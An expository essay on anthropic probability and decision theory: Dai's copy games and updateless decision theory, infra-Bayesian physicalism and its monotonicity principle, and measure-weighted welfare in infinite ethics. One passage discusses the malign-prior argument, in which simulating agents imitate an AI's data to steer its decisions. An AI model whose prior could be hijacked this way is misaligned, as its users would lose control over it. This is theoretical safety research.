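Philosophers still debate the puzzle without using program length. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, imagines that Beauty dreams. While dreaming, she gives heads a probability of 1/2. When she wakes and takes into account that someone woke her today, the probability falls below 1/2. This argument uses only principles already accepted by followers of David Lewis, who defended the answer 1/2. Two further assumptions about her dreams lead to 1/3. UDASSA's supporters could choose a locator that gives 1/3, but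 then Ackermans's argument, rather than description length, would justify the answer.

### Dai's die

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, argued that nobody needs a probability of being a particular observer. The argument uses a game in which a mad scientist makes 90 more copies of you if a ten-sided die lands on 0, and supports your family if you guess correctly whether it did. The copies are identical, deterministic simulations, so they all give the same answer.

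Counting the copies equally gives 0 a probability of 0.91. But a commenter on *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* calculated that if the copies share the weight of one person, each takes about 6.5 extra bits to specify and the probability stays at 0.1. Dai's answer, "no", doesn't depend on either number, because answering "no" supports his family in nine outcomes out of ten however many copies there are.

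Both probabilities can lead to the same choice. If you assign 0 a probability of 0.91, you may reason that 91 copies jointly win a single prize, so your share of the credit is 1/91. Answering "yes" is worth 0.91/91, or 0.01, and answering "no" is worth 0.09. If you instead assign 0 a probability of 0.1 and take full credit, the values are 0.1 and 0.9. "No" is worth nine times as much as "yes" either way, so you can't tell from the choice which probability is right.

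Armstrong reasons in the same way. He argues that a few principles settle the variants of Sleeping Beauty once the decision problem is fully specified, and he extends the method to agents who are not identical. He presents the theory as practically useful, not as the ideal decision theory.

Dai (2002) had moved in this direction five years earlier, with an example in which two copies, A and B, each choose between two options and their winnings go to the same person. A wins a good television with option 1 and a worse one with option 2. B wins a stereo with option 1 and the good television with option 2. Suppose this person likes any television better than a stereo but has little use for a second one. A copy that doesn't know whether it is A or B might consider each prize separately and choose option 2. If both do so, they win two televisions, when they could have won the good one and a stereo.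 Dai concluded that copies need game theory because their decisions interact.

In a reply to the 2007 game, Stathis Papaioannou pointed out that the scientist duplicates you but not your family. If the scientist copied your family too, "yes" would support 91 families in one outcome, and "no" would support one family in each of nine outcomes. Someone who counted every family equally should then say "yes". The same change would matter if you wanted a reward for yourself.

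Finney asked what would happen if the copies led separate lives for a few days. He thought it would then be very plausible that you belonged to the larger group, but you would still choose the answer that gave your family the best chance. He concluded that the game doesn't test the probability. Dai asked "so why bother?" because he agreed that people would ignore the probability.

Finney has a point, since the game shows that you can choose well without a probability of being a given copy. Such a probability may still exist, though. The game also counts against using SIA or any other weighting of observers to decide what to do, not just program length.

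### Choosing for the whole multiverse

Dai concluded that what matters is the measure of the outcomes you care about, not your own measure. He wrote that the two were strictly proportional before minds could be copied, which explains why it feels natural to reason from your own measure. In the discussion that Nelson started a month later, Dai gave another example, in which someone offers to toss a coin, vaporize you on heads and exactly double your measure on tails. A selfish person who cared only about the total measure of their future experiences should be indifferent, since they would have none half the time and twice as much the other half. Dai found this counterintuitive.

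He then sketched a rule for making decisions without assuming any probabilities. Let S be everything an agent knows about the multiverse, and E its memories and observations. Let C(E, A) be all the logical consequences of everyone with the memories and observations E choosing option A. The agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers

S ∪ C(E, A) to S ∪ C(E, B)

where ∪ combines two sets of statements. The agent compares two complete descriptions of the multiverse and doesn't have to ask which of the people with memories E it is.

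Probabilities return as a special case when an agent's preferences about separate regions of the multiverse can be added together. The size of each region's contribution then plays the role of its probability. But preferences need not be additive. Dai imagined someone whose first choice is an apple in universe A and an orange in universe B, followed by the reverse, then apples in both, then oranges in both. This person wants B to have an orange if A has an apple, but an apple if A has an orange, so no separate value for the fruit in B can represent both preferences. Dai saw nothing irrational in these preferences for someone who believes both universes exist.

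This sketch was a forerunner of Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). In one version, UDT1.1, an agent chooses a complete rule for turning inputs into outputs, instead of only the best output for the input it received. Suppose Omega copies you and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other, and both get $10 if their choices differ. The rule "choose A if your number is 1, otherwise B" wins the money for both, but knowing your own number is not enough without such a rule. The agent can work out this rule without assigning a probability to being either copy.

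Dai still used description length to decide how much to care about a universe, and Nelson's gas makes this difficult. Dai first said he would disregard the gas as too arbitrary, but Nelson replied that it is simple. Dai then argued that decisions there have no consequences. Nelson answered that they do, because in his example the fluctuation lasts until November 1. Someone who weighted the gas universe by its short program might spend all their savings by October 31. To avoid this, they need a reason to care little about people in the fluctuation, such as the number of bits it takes to find them.

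## Can an agent recognise itself in the world without paying for an address?

Dai's rule depends on what everyone with the agent's memories chooses, but it doesn't specify how to find those people in a physical world. A locator could find each of them, but specifying it takes bits. In late 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory meant to work without locators. Its agent knows its own program and checks whether the physical world runs it. Roughly, the world runs a program if a different output from the program would require a different physical state.

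### Sets of probability distributions

A Bayesian agent describes its uncertainty with a single probability distribution, while an infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of distributions and judges each option by its worst expected result over the set. Suppose all an infra-Bayesian agent knows about a coin is that the chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $1 on tails has an expected value between −$0.40 and $0.20, so the agent values it at −$0.40 and refuses. It also refuses the opposite bet, whose worst expected value is −$0.20. A Bayesian agent that settled on 0.45 would accept the bet on tails. Economists call uncertainty without a definite probability Knightian, after Frank Knight.

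Such sets help when the truth may lie outside everything the agent can model. *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in the online mathematics encyclopedia nLab, calls this situation non-realizable. An agent inside the world is in this situation because it can't compute the world that contains it. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a stream of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern and the odd ones are beyond the agent's understanding. A Bayesian might treat the odd bits as fair coin flips. If only a third of them are 1s, this mistake can prevent the Bayesian from learning the pattern in the even bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can state the pattern and allow every distribution for the odd bits. If the truth is anywhere in the set, the agent's expected result is at least as good as the worst case in the set.

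### Facts about programs and facts about physics

A hypothesis in this theory covers physics and computation together. Let Φ be the set of possible physical states, where each state φ is a complete history of the universe. Let Γ be the set of "computational universes", where each γ assigns an output to every program under consideration. With two programs that output one bit each, Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one of them can be mathematically correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs doesn't know which. Programs that never halt are assigned outputs too, which is harmless because nothing in the world could contradict them.

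The hypothesis, Ξ, is a set of what Kosoy and Appel call contributions. A contribution distributes weight over pairs (γ, φ) like a probability distribution, except that the weights may add up to less than 1. If Ξ contains a contribution, it also contains every contribution with smaller weights, as well as all mixtures of its members. Using pairs allows beliefs about computation and physics to depend on each other. For example, someone who starts a long calculation doesn't know the result or which number will appear on the screen, but does know that the two will match.

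The theory adds a third item, α, to express which programs the world runs. α is the set of computational universes that the physical history leaves open. If α is {00, 01}, the history determines that the first program outputs 0 but leaves the second program's output open, so the world runs the first program but not the second. If α is {00, 11}, the history determines only that the two outputs agree.

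In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), Marcus Ogren uses the example of 7 × 9. If every member of α gives the answer 63, the multiplication takes place somewhere, perhaps in a calculator, someone's head or a 7-by-9 grid of objects. If the members disagree, nothing in the whole history depends on the answer.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform turns the hypothesis Ξ into a set Br(Ξ) of contributions over triples (γ, α, φ). A contribution ω belongs to Br(Ξ) exactly when it meets two conditions:

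1. In every triple (γ, α, φ) that has any weight in ω, γ is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr χ (s × id)∗ ω ∈ Ξ.

The first condition requires the actual outputs to be among those that the history leaves open. The formula in the second condition is read from right to left. The function s maps each computational universe to another or to itself. The operation (s × id)∗ moves the weight of each triple (γ, α, φ) to (s(γ), α, φ), which changes the outputs but not α or φ. Next, χ deletes the weight of every triple in which s(γ) is not in α. Finally, pr drops α and leaves weights on pairs (s(γ), φ). The result must be one of the contributions in Ξ.

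If the history leaves an output open, changing that output while keeping the same history should still give something the hypothesis allows. The deletion step removes changes that the history rules out.

### A lamp and a one-bit program

Suppose a single program, P, outputs one bit, so Γ = {0, 1}. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the bit. In one world, a wire connects the computer to a lamp, which is lit if P outputs 1 and dark if it outputs 0. The hypothesis therefore allows the pairs (0, dark) and (1, lit), and mixtures of them.

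If this history left P's output open, the triple (0, {0, 1}, dark) should pass the test. When s changes every output to 1, the triple becomes (1, {0, 1}, dark), which survives the deletion because 1 is in {0, 1}. Dropping α gives (1, dark), which the hypothesis rules out, so the triple fails. The triple (0, {0}, dark) passes because the same change gives (1, {0}, dark), which the deletion removes. This leaves the contribution with no weight, which every hypothesis contains. So α has to be {0} or {1}, and the world runs P.

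In another world, someone has cut the wire, and the lamp is always dark. The hypothesis now allows both (0, dark) and (1, dark), so the triple (0, {0, 1}, dark) passes. But (0, {0}, dark) still passes, so the transform leaves open whether the world runs P.

A faulty wire gives an intermediate result. Suppose the lamp is dark with probability 0.8 if P outputs 0, and with probability 0.3 if P outputs 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 on dark and 0.2 on lit, a total of 0.5, so the chance that the world doesn't run P is at most 0.5.

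This test doesn't work with ordinary probabilities. If the agent in the example of the lamp with the cut wire gives each output a probability of exactly 1/2, its hypothesis allows a weight of at most 1/2 on (0, dark) and at most 1/2 on (1, dark). To express that the world doesn't run P, ω would put 1/2 on (0, {0, 1}, dark) and 1/2 on (1, {0, 1}, dark). But if s changes every output to 0, the whole weight of 1 lands on (0, dark), which exceeds the limit of 1/2. Any ω with a total weight of 1 must therefore use {0} and {1}, so P counts as running although nothing depends on it. A contribution can avoid this only by giving up half of its weight, or 99.9 percent of it if there are a thousand equally likely outputs. P also counts as running if the agent is certain of the output. The theory needs sets of distributions because, for a Bayesian, more or less every program always counts as running.

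### How the agent finds itself

Let G be the robot's program, which takes a history h of observations and actions and outputs the next action. The robot can obtain the text of G by quining, a standard technique that lets a program reproduce its own code.

Suppose h ends with a black camera frame, and G can respond by turning left or right. The robot considers whether, under a given hypothesis, the physical world would differ depending on which way G turns. If it would, the world runs G on h, so the hypothesis predicts that the robot will see a black frame. Otherwise, the hypothesis makes no such prediction. The robot doesn't need the coordinates of its camera or a rule for reading the charge in each sensor cell.

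Evidence affects the agent's behaviour indirectly, because the agent chooses a complete policy in advance. Suppose hypotheses A and B are equally likely. Under A, the world runs G on a red frame, and under B, it runs G on a green one. The agent's choice for red frames affects its results only under A, so when it sees red, it behaves as if A were true, even though it never lowered the probability of B. In the same way, it can ignore worlds that don't contain it.

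This also makes theories of the agent's origin useful. The higher the probability a hypothesis assigns to the world running G, the more it influences a physicalist agent's decisions. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it gains nothing from a theory, such as evolution, that explains why it exists.

Someone could start the robot with ten years of invented memories, and if the robot had to allow for this, it could never learn from experience. The agent therefore needs an extra rule. It treats its policy as controlling G(h) only if the world also runs G on every earlier part of h and the remembered actions are ones G would have taken. Kosoy told Filan that sleep doesn't break this continuity, since the sequence of observations and actions resumes where it stopped. A Boltzmann brain with memories of a life that never happened wouldn't meet these conditions, so its actions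 wouldn't count as controlled by the agent's policy.

### Which bits remain

Suppose physics takes 160,000 bits, as Hutter guessed, and the camera's locator takes another 10,000. A Cartesian hypothesis has to include both, so it starts with a weight of 2^(−170,000), while the physicalist one omits the locator and starts with 2^(−160,000). Rivals that single out the robot, such as the hypothesis that a towel over the camera changes a constant of nature, also lose their advantage, because a physicalist agent's version has to either describe that camera in terms of physics or refer to the world running G on a black frame. The second option takes about as many bits as G itself.

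An extra 10,000 bits of description length cause a Solomonoff predictor to make only a limited number of extra mistakes, but Kosoy and Appel argue that learning to act can be much slower than learning to predict. For example, an agent that gets a reward only for entering the right 20-bit password may need a million attempts.

The hypothesis must still include the physical theory, whose length still depends on the reference machine. It must also connect programs with physical states. When Filan asked whether the agent gets this connection automatically, Kosoy answered that the prior allows every possible connection, including none, and that the agent uses experience to narrow them down. A skeptic could object that "these atoms run G" is itself a bridge rule.

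A defender's best answer may be that one general law can connect all programs with physics. If the laws of physics are a program T, and the physical states are T's outputs, then the robot's movements depend on G because T's calculation contains G's. The agent has to work out this mathematical fact, but it isn't a separate part of the physical theory. Whether the answer succeeds depends on the prior, which Kosoy and Appel had not fully defined. Kosoy suggested building it like Solomonoff's prior, but from programs that can also access a source of Knightian uncertainty.

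The code of G adds no bits to the hypothesis because the robot already has it; in effect, whoever builds the robot supplies those bits. A Cartesian agent could perhaps discover physicalism as one hypothesis among others, but that hypothesis would have to include the agent's own code. Kosoy pointed out that this is impossible for AIXI, whose code would be infinitely long because no finite program computes it. An agent with access to a computer that runs a short version of its code might be able to do this.

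### Copies, branches and simulators

Left and Right, the identical observers at opposite ends of a row, were a problem because the choice of reference machine determined which was easier to find. In Kosoy's theory, they run the same program on the same input, so their locations need not be compared. The thickness of a computer is irrelevant for the same reason.

The test also gives clearer answers about encryption and bricks. Moving an encrypted mind's key to another galaxy doesn't change the result, because the history as a whole would still be different if the mind's thoughts were. A brick shows no sign of running the robot's program, however large a table someone uses to interpret its vibrations, because the vibrations would be the same whatever the program's output. The counting program shows no sign of running it either, because its digits never depend on what a robot decides.

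By contrast, Schmidhuber's program that runs every computable universe does run G, on a vast number of inputs. Kosoy and Appel argue that such hypotheses usually have little influence, because everything happens whatever the agent chooses. Hutter's rule penalises these theories by counting the length of the locator they need to make predictions, whereas a physicalist agent disregards them because they make little difference to its decisions. They could still matter to an unusual agent that cared only about its actions, not its observations.

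One drawback of doing without locators is that the robot's values, rather than the prior, must determine how much each observer matters. Suppose someone is about to copy the robot into a red room and a green room. The theory gives no probability of seeing red, because the world runs G on both inputs. The robot can only choose what to do in each room and weigh the copies by its values. The 2021 version considered only the copy that was best off, so if the copy in the red room loses nothing and the one in the green room loses 10, the robot's total loss is 0.

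Kosoy thinks the theory may also remove the branches of quantum mechanics. In the construction she described to Filan, every measurable quantity has a definite value. The Born rule determines the probabilities for each quantity separately, and the correlations between quantities are subject to Knightian uncertainty. The agent's worst case is a world that runs as few programs as possible. Except in strange experiments on the agent itself, this leaves a single world with ordinary randomness, so no locator has to specify a branch. At the time, she had proved this only in some simple special cases and had sketched the general proof.

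Dropping the locator also weakens the malign-prior argument, in which agents in a simple universe imitate someone's data to influence that person's decisions. Kosoy suggested that a simpler way of reading the data might save the imitators a hundred bits, making their hypothesis 2^100 times as likely. A physicalist agent doesn't count those bits. She also described the attack as a failure of agreement, since an AI and its user see the same events but the AI concludes that it is in a simulation because its prior starts from its own point of view. Robert Aumann proved that people who share a prior and know each other's conclusions cannot knowingly disagree. Kosoy conjectures a similar theorem for physicalist agents in the same universe.

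Nobody has proved this, and dropping the locator does not remove any advantage the imitators get from simpler physics. If a Game of Life universe takes 128 bits, as Xu estimated, it is still much shorter than known physics at 160,000 bits. Kosoy and Appel accept that attacks remain possible, but they expect that the false hypothesis will no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one.

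### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can never rule out that a program is running, and the lamp with the cut wire was one example of this. If a triple passes the test with some set α, it also passes with any subset of α that contains γ. This is because a smaller α only makes the test delete more weight, and whenever Ξ contains a contribution, it also contains every contribution with smaller weights.

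Kosoy accepts this because any description of the world may be incomplete. We might describe a room in terms of furniture, then atoms, then quantum fields, and each finer description could reveal programs that the coarser one missed. Perhaps something smaller than quantum fields encodes suffering people. An agent can gain evidence that a program is running, but it can't rule out that a program is running at some deeper level.

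Combined with worst-case reasoning, this has a disturbing effect. The agent's values take the form of a loss function L(γ, α), which depends on the outputs of programs and on which programs run. Suppose the agent can start a program or leave it alone, and nothing else in the world depends on the program. Its worst-case losses are:

| Program | Agent starts it | Agent leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
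| A happy life (loss of 0 if it runs, 10 if not) | 0 | 10 |
| A life of pain (loss of 10 if it runs, 0 if not) | 10 | 10 |

The agent starts the happy life but is indifferent about the painful one, because in the worst case the painful life's program is running anyway. This is an instance of the monotonicity principle, which says that the agent can only behave as if running more programs were never worse. For a selfish agent, death is the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never be bad. For an agent that cares about the world, nothing is worse than the destruction of everything, and adding a separate world full of misery does no harm.

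Most people disagree with this principle, because they can imagine lives that would be better not to begin and want some experiences never to occur. Kosoy called it the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework. In 2021, she and Appel considered several possible responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since there is no reason evolution would have made them so. People who prefer death to a terrible life may be giving some probability to an afterlife. The theory may also be wrong, or we may have to accept its consequences.

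Kosoy and Appel also argued that the damage might be limited if an AI adopted a person's values in this form. The AI would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something worse, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them bad, though it would usually have no reason to.

In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, David Matolcsi rejects this reassurance and argues that the problem goes beyond physicalism. He assumes that torturing many perfect clones identically is less than proportionally worse than torturing one. An infra-Bayesian agent can then create a person and torture them for a hundred years so that a child gets an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about anything it hasn't observed, so the insides of quarks may already contain countless copies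 of this torture, and one more adds almost nothing. It doesn't assume the same about the ice cream, because extra copies of that would be good. Matolcsi objects to this asymmetry. An ordinary agent might also suspect that a huge universe contains many copies of everything, but it would have no reason to expect more torture than ice cream.

Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be running somewhere. Her theory assumes this because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent moves to a finer description of the world, and she conjectures that learning requires this good behavior. Her reply answers the claim that infra-Bayesianism always leads to the problem, but the 2021 theory still has the problem because it makes this assumption. Matolcsi admits that counting every clone in full would remove the problem, but this would require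 rebuilding the theory, which ignores the number of copies.

Another commenter criticized worst-case reasoning itself. Random interference usually makes things worse, as it would in a city or a human body, so pessimism is often sensible. But random meteorite strikes on a minefield would destroy some mines and make it safer. The commenter proposed that the imagined adversary should push the world toward a random state instead of the worst one.

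### Keeping only the programs that must run

Ogren presents a different remedy and credits the mathematics to Kosoy. He calls the 2021 version the liberal bridge transform and defines a conservative one. The conservative transform starts with the contributions in Br(Ξ) and keeps only those in which α is as large as possible, so that the physical history settles as few facts as possible. It then applies every change of outputs s that the test allows, and adds the mixtures and smaller contributions needed to make a proper hypothesis. As a result, a program runs only if something in the hypothesis requires it to.

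With the cut wire, the liberal transform allowed both (0, {0}, dark) and (0, {0, 1}, dark). The conservative transform drops the first because the second has a larger α. The agent can now be sure that the world doesn't run P, so leaving the painful program alone has a loss of 0 instead of 10. A selfish agent also no longer has to consider only its best-off copy. It could, for example, average over all its copies.

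The new hypotheses keep some sensible restrictions. They can include a program's output as a fact only if the world runs that program. If one program runs exactly when a second program outputs 0, the world must also determine whether the second outputs 0, which for a one-bit program means running it. An agent can still know something about a computation without running all of it. For instance, it can conclude that an experience would be unpleasant without simulating it in detail.

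The drawback is that learning more can now introduce possibilities that the agent had excluded. In Ogren's counterexample, there is one physical state, φ, and two computational universes, 1 and 2. An agent that knows nothing allows both (1, φ) and (2, φ). The conservative transform always gives α = {1, 2}, so the agent is certain that the physical world does not settle the computational facts. If the agent then narrows its hypothesis to (1, φ) alone, the transform gives α = {1}, which the agent had ruled out when it knew less. The liberal transform avoids this because it allowed {1} from the start.

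In other words, complete ignorance about how computation and physics are related becomes confidence that they are unrelated. Most people would probably find this defect easier to accept than indifference to suffering. But the 2021 theory accepted monotonicity partly to avoid such reversals, which may make it harder to prove that an agent learns. Ogren calls the lack of a theory of learning the biggest remaining hole. Researchers still need to bound how much worse a physicalist agent does than one that knew the right hypothesis from the start. Kosoy expects monotonicity to still have some effect there, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't.

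### What running a program commits one to

Another doubt is whether "the world runs this program" is an objective statement. The answer depends on the agent's hypothesis, and any mathematical fact in that hypothesis counts as settled by the physical world. An agent certain that 7 × 9 = 63 must conclude that the world contains this fact. Kosoy and Appel reply that it does, because the agent is part of the world and its memory now records the answer. This reply works for facts the agent has learned, but is less convincing for facts its designers built into its prior. Kosoy and Appel leave a proof that different agents would agree for future work.

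The theory also commits the agent to caring about computations, not what carries them out. Filan asked about two cases, a quantum world that simulates a classical one and a classical world that simulates a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that an agent's values could hardly differ between them. She said this could seem objectionable, or liberating because it removes the puzzle of how a simulated thing differs from a real one. People who want their friends to exist, not merely be simulated, will probably find it objectionable. Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism", partly because it treats a physical theory as meaningless without beliefs about computation.

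She has also proposed a variant, the "transcartesian" AI, for people who don't see themselves as just one more program in the world. Each of this AI's hypotheses includes a map from physical states to the user's observations and actions, and the AI's values can refer to those directly. Such values need not obey the monotonicity principle, so the user can want an experience never to occur. But the map is a bridge rule, so the AI again has to count the bits needed to describe it.

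## Can locating costs give an infinite universe a finite value?

An agent whose values determine how much each observer matters needs a way to add the observers up, and ordinary addition fails if there are infinitely many. Suppose infinitely many people each have a welfare of 1. Their total welfare is infinite, and it stays infinite if someone tortures a thousand of them or if everyone's welfare rises to 2. An agent that compares worlds by total welfare therefore has no reason to prefer one of these worlds to another. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis" and considers it a devastating problem for theories that add up welfare.

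If some people are happy and others suffer, the total may not exist. Carlsmith imagines infinitely many people at +2 and infinitely many at −1. The sum grows without limit if we count one −1 after each +2, but falls without limit if we count three.

One can avoid much of this by counting only the welfare an action adds or removes. Torturing a thousand people is then as bad in an infinite world as in a finite one. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, similarly argue that under many theories we can reason as if the universe contained only the part we can affect, provided that this part is finite.

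But an action may affect infinitely many people even without exotic physics. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people may be just like you and face the same choices. Suppose you can either donate $5,000, which would save a life, or spend it on a family vacation. Carlsmith points out that if you treat your choice as evidence of what all these people will choose, donating saves infinitely many lives and sacrifices infinitely many vacations. Dai's rule, which considers the consequences of everyone with your memories choosing the same option, gives the same result.

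### Weighting welfare by measure

UDASSA suggests another solution, which is to multiply the welfare of each observer-moment by its measure before adding. Let u(x) be the welfare of observer-moment x, and let m(x | w) be the chance that a random locator finds x in world w. The value of the world is

V(w) = the sum of m(x | w) × u(x) over all observer-moments x

This sum is always finite if individual welfare has a limit. Suppose no observer-moment is better than +M or worse than −M. The weights add up to at most 1, so

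the sum of m(x | w) × |u(x)| ≤ M × (the sum of m(x | w)) ≤ M

The sum of the terms' absolute values is finite, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. An agent that is unsure which world is real can average V(w) over the possible worlds, and the average also lies between −M and M.

As a simple example, let every person have a single observer-moment, and let person n have a weight of 2^(−n). Two worlds contain the same people:

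| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 | 1/256 | … |
| Welfare in world A | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | … |
| Welfare in world B | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | … |

Neither world has an ordinary total, since both have infinitely many people at 2 and infinitely many at −1. In A, the people at 2 have a combined weight of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3, so the value of A is 2 × 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. In B, they have a combined weight of 1/2 + 1/32 + 1/512 + … = 8/15, so the value of B is 2 × 8/15 − 7/15 = 3/5.

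A limit on the total also prevents a remote chance of an infinite reward from overriding everything else. In an example from Carlsmith, everyone in a finite world is miserable, and you can press one of two buttons. The blue button is certain to create a utopia that lasts for trillions of years. The red button has a one in Graham's number chance of creating a utopia that lasts forever. Graham's number is finite but far too large to write out. If an endless utopia has infinite value, the red button has infinite expected value. With measure as the weight, an endless utopia is worth at most M, so the red button is almost worthless.

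The weights can also be used to make harder comparisons, but the answer may depend on how fast the weights shrink. Carlsmith discusses an infinite line of immortal people who all start out happy (+1). On day 1 the first person becomes sad (−1) forever, on day 2 the second person does, and so on. On any day only finitely many people are sad, yet each person has finitely many happy days and infinitely many sad ones. In the opposite world, everyone starts out sad and people become happy one by one. Carlsmith would choose this opposite world, because everyone in it eventually becomes happy forever.

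If day j in the life of person i has a weight of 2^(−i) × 2^(−j), the first world has a value of −1/3 and the second +1/3, which agrees with Carlsmith's choice. But if the weights fall by only 10 percent from one person to the next, while still halving from day to day, the values are about +0.64 and −0.64, and the first world is better. The actual rates depend on the shortest locators, and therefore on the reference machine.

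### Welfare without a limit

The proof fails if individual welfare has no limit. For example, if person n has a weight of 2^(−n) and a welfare of 2^n, each person adds 1 to the total, so the total is again infinite.

When weights are based on description length, welfare can especially easily grow faster than the weights shrink, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. If a 100-bit program locates an observer-moment with a welfare of one googolplex, that moment adds at least a googolplex divided by 2^100 to the total, and dividing by 2^100 removes only about 30 of the zeros. A slightly longer program can describe a far larger number.

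De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that this happens with every unbounded computable utility function. In his setting, an agent is about to try a new input on an unknown environment. It considers every computable environment that fits its past data, and the prior probabilities of these environments don't shrink faster than every computable function. The proof has three steps.

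1. Number all programs, and let B(n) be the largest output among the first n programs, ignoring those that never halt. No computable function f can stay ahead of B. If one did, someone could write a program that looks up its own number p and outputs f(p) + 1, and B(p) would then be larger than f(p).
2. A computable procedure turns each program into an environment that fits all the past data and then gives the agent at least as much utility, positive or negative, as the size of the program's output.
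3. Because the procedure is computable, the probabilities of these environments shrink no faster than some computable function. B repeatedly outgrows that function, so infinitely many environments have a probability times utility of at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't settle on a finite value.

So a computable utility function has a finite expected value exactly when it is bounded. The same reasoning works for observer-moments instead of environments, even in an empty world, because a locator can print the observer-moment without using any information from the world.

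De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and cares only about its perceptions. If the agent's utility function is computable and has no upper or lower limit, every policy has an undefined expected utility. He suggests that bounding the utility function may be the simplest solution. One could also exclude some computable environments, or let utility depend on more than perceptions, though the sum might still diverge.

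His other suggestion is a utility function that no program can compute, such as the description length of everything the agent perceives. This works with the sample prior in his paper, which gives program number n a weight of 2^(−n), but not with the universal distribution, whose weights fall more slowly. The universal distribution gives the number n a weight of at least roughly 1/(n (log n)²). Multiplying this by a description length of about log n gives roughly 1/(n log n), which sums to infinity over all n.

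A limit on human welfare seems reasonable. A brain of a given size has a finite number of distinguishable states, so one must be the best and one the worst. The assumption is more doubtful if minds can grow forever and larger minds can be happier or suffer more.

### Respecting improvements and treating people alike

Economists have studied a simpler form of the problem, which is how to give every infinite list of welfare levels a number that measures how good it is. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no such numbering can meet two seemingly obvious requirements, even if everyone's welfare is either 0 or 1. The first is that the number rises if someone becomes better off and nobody becomes worse off. The second is that it stays the same if two people trade welfare levels.

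The proof begins by matching each person with a different fraction between 0 and 1, which is possible because one can list all the fractions in a sequence. For any real number p between 0 and 1, let World p be the world in which exactly the people with fractions below p are happy. World p+, which is World p with one more person happy, must have a higher number than World p.

For any real number q larger than p, World q has infinitely many happy people who are not happy in World p. If the extra person in World p+ isn't happy in World q, we can have that person trade places in World q with someone who is happy there but not in World p. The trade doesn't change World q's number. Everyone who is happy in World p+ is now happy in World q, along with infinitely many others, so World q has a higher number than World p+.

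Every p therefore has its own gap, between the numbers of World p and World p+, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so there can't be a separate fraction for every gap, and the ranking can't exist.

Measure-weighted welfare does not meet the second requirement. If the first two people in world A swap welfare levels, the world's value falls from 1 to 1/4. Measure-weighted welfare does meet the first requirement because everyone has a positive weight, so any improvement raises the sum.

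If infinitely many people may trade places at once, the two requirements conflict even if we only rank worlds and don't assign them numerical values. Suppose world A is better than world B for persons 3, 7, 11 and so on, and worse for nobody. We can still pair each person in A with a person in B who has the same welfare, so the worlds must be equally good under any rule that treats people interchangeably. Carlsmith, who uses an example with the same structure, would rather give up interchangeability. One reason is that if infinitely many people are suffering, this kind of interchangeability implies that adding infinitely many more who suffer equally makes nothing worse.

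However, raising everyone's welfare is guaranteed to raise measure-weighted welfare only if people keep the same locations. Suppose everyone has a welfare of 1, so the value is 1. An action raises everyone's welfare to 1.5 but moves each person one place along the line, leaving the first place empty. The value falls to 1.5 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …) = 0.75, even though everyone is better off.

### Discounting by time or place

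Economists often give less weight to welfare further in the future, which keeps total welfare over an endless future finite if welfare is bounded. To handle infinite space, they would have to discount distant places too. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Carlsmith quotes, observed that nobody thinks we may care less about the effects of our acts "at some rate n percent per yard", and he thought discounting by time was no better justified.

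Locating costs can reduce the value of future lives much less than ordinary discounting does. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts about 10^43 times less than a life today. But if a locator gives the date as the number of years since the Big Bang, both dates are about 14 billion and take the same number of bits. In the prefix-free code used earlier for numbering computers, the code for a date won't get longer until more than 3 billion years from now. An ordinary discount also depends on when the person deciding lives, so people in different centuries value the same life differently, while people who use the same reference machine would agree on that life's locating cost.

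Another method compares worlds by the welfare inside a bubble of space and time that expands at the same rate in both. Carlsmith objects that it rewards packing people closely together. If an endless row of paradise planets never interacted, pulling them an inch closer together would, by this method, be good enough to justify adding any finite number of hellish planets, although nobody on the original planets would notice the change. The method also often can't rank two worlds when the places in one have no natural counterparts in the other. Measure-weighted welfare avoids this second problem because it assigns each world its own number.

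### Counting people by their address

The chief ethical objection to weighting welfare by measure is that it treats identical people unequally because of where they are. Carlsmith regards all such unequal weights as arbitrary discrimination, since people at complicated addresses are just as real as everyone else. He sees even less reason to favor people at simple addresses than to favor people nearby, because the simplicity of a location plays no part in how we ordinarily see the world.

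In the example with weights of 2^(−n), suppose the person at the second place has a welfare of 1 and all the other places are empty. The value is 1/4. Moving this person to the first place raises it to 1/2, although the move makes no difference to them. Now suppose the move requires filling every place from the fourth onward with someone whose welfare is −1. These people subtract 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/8, which leaves 3/8, still more than 1/4. Under this rule, it is therefore better to create infinitely many suffering people in order to move one happy person to a place that is simpler to describe. Carlsmith considers this ethically unacceptable, and most people would surely agree.

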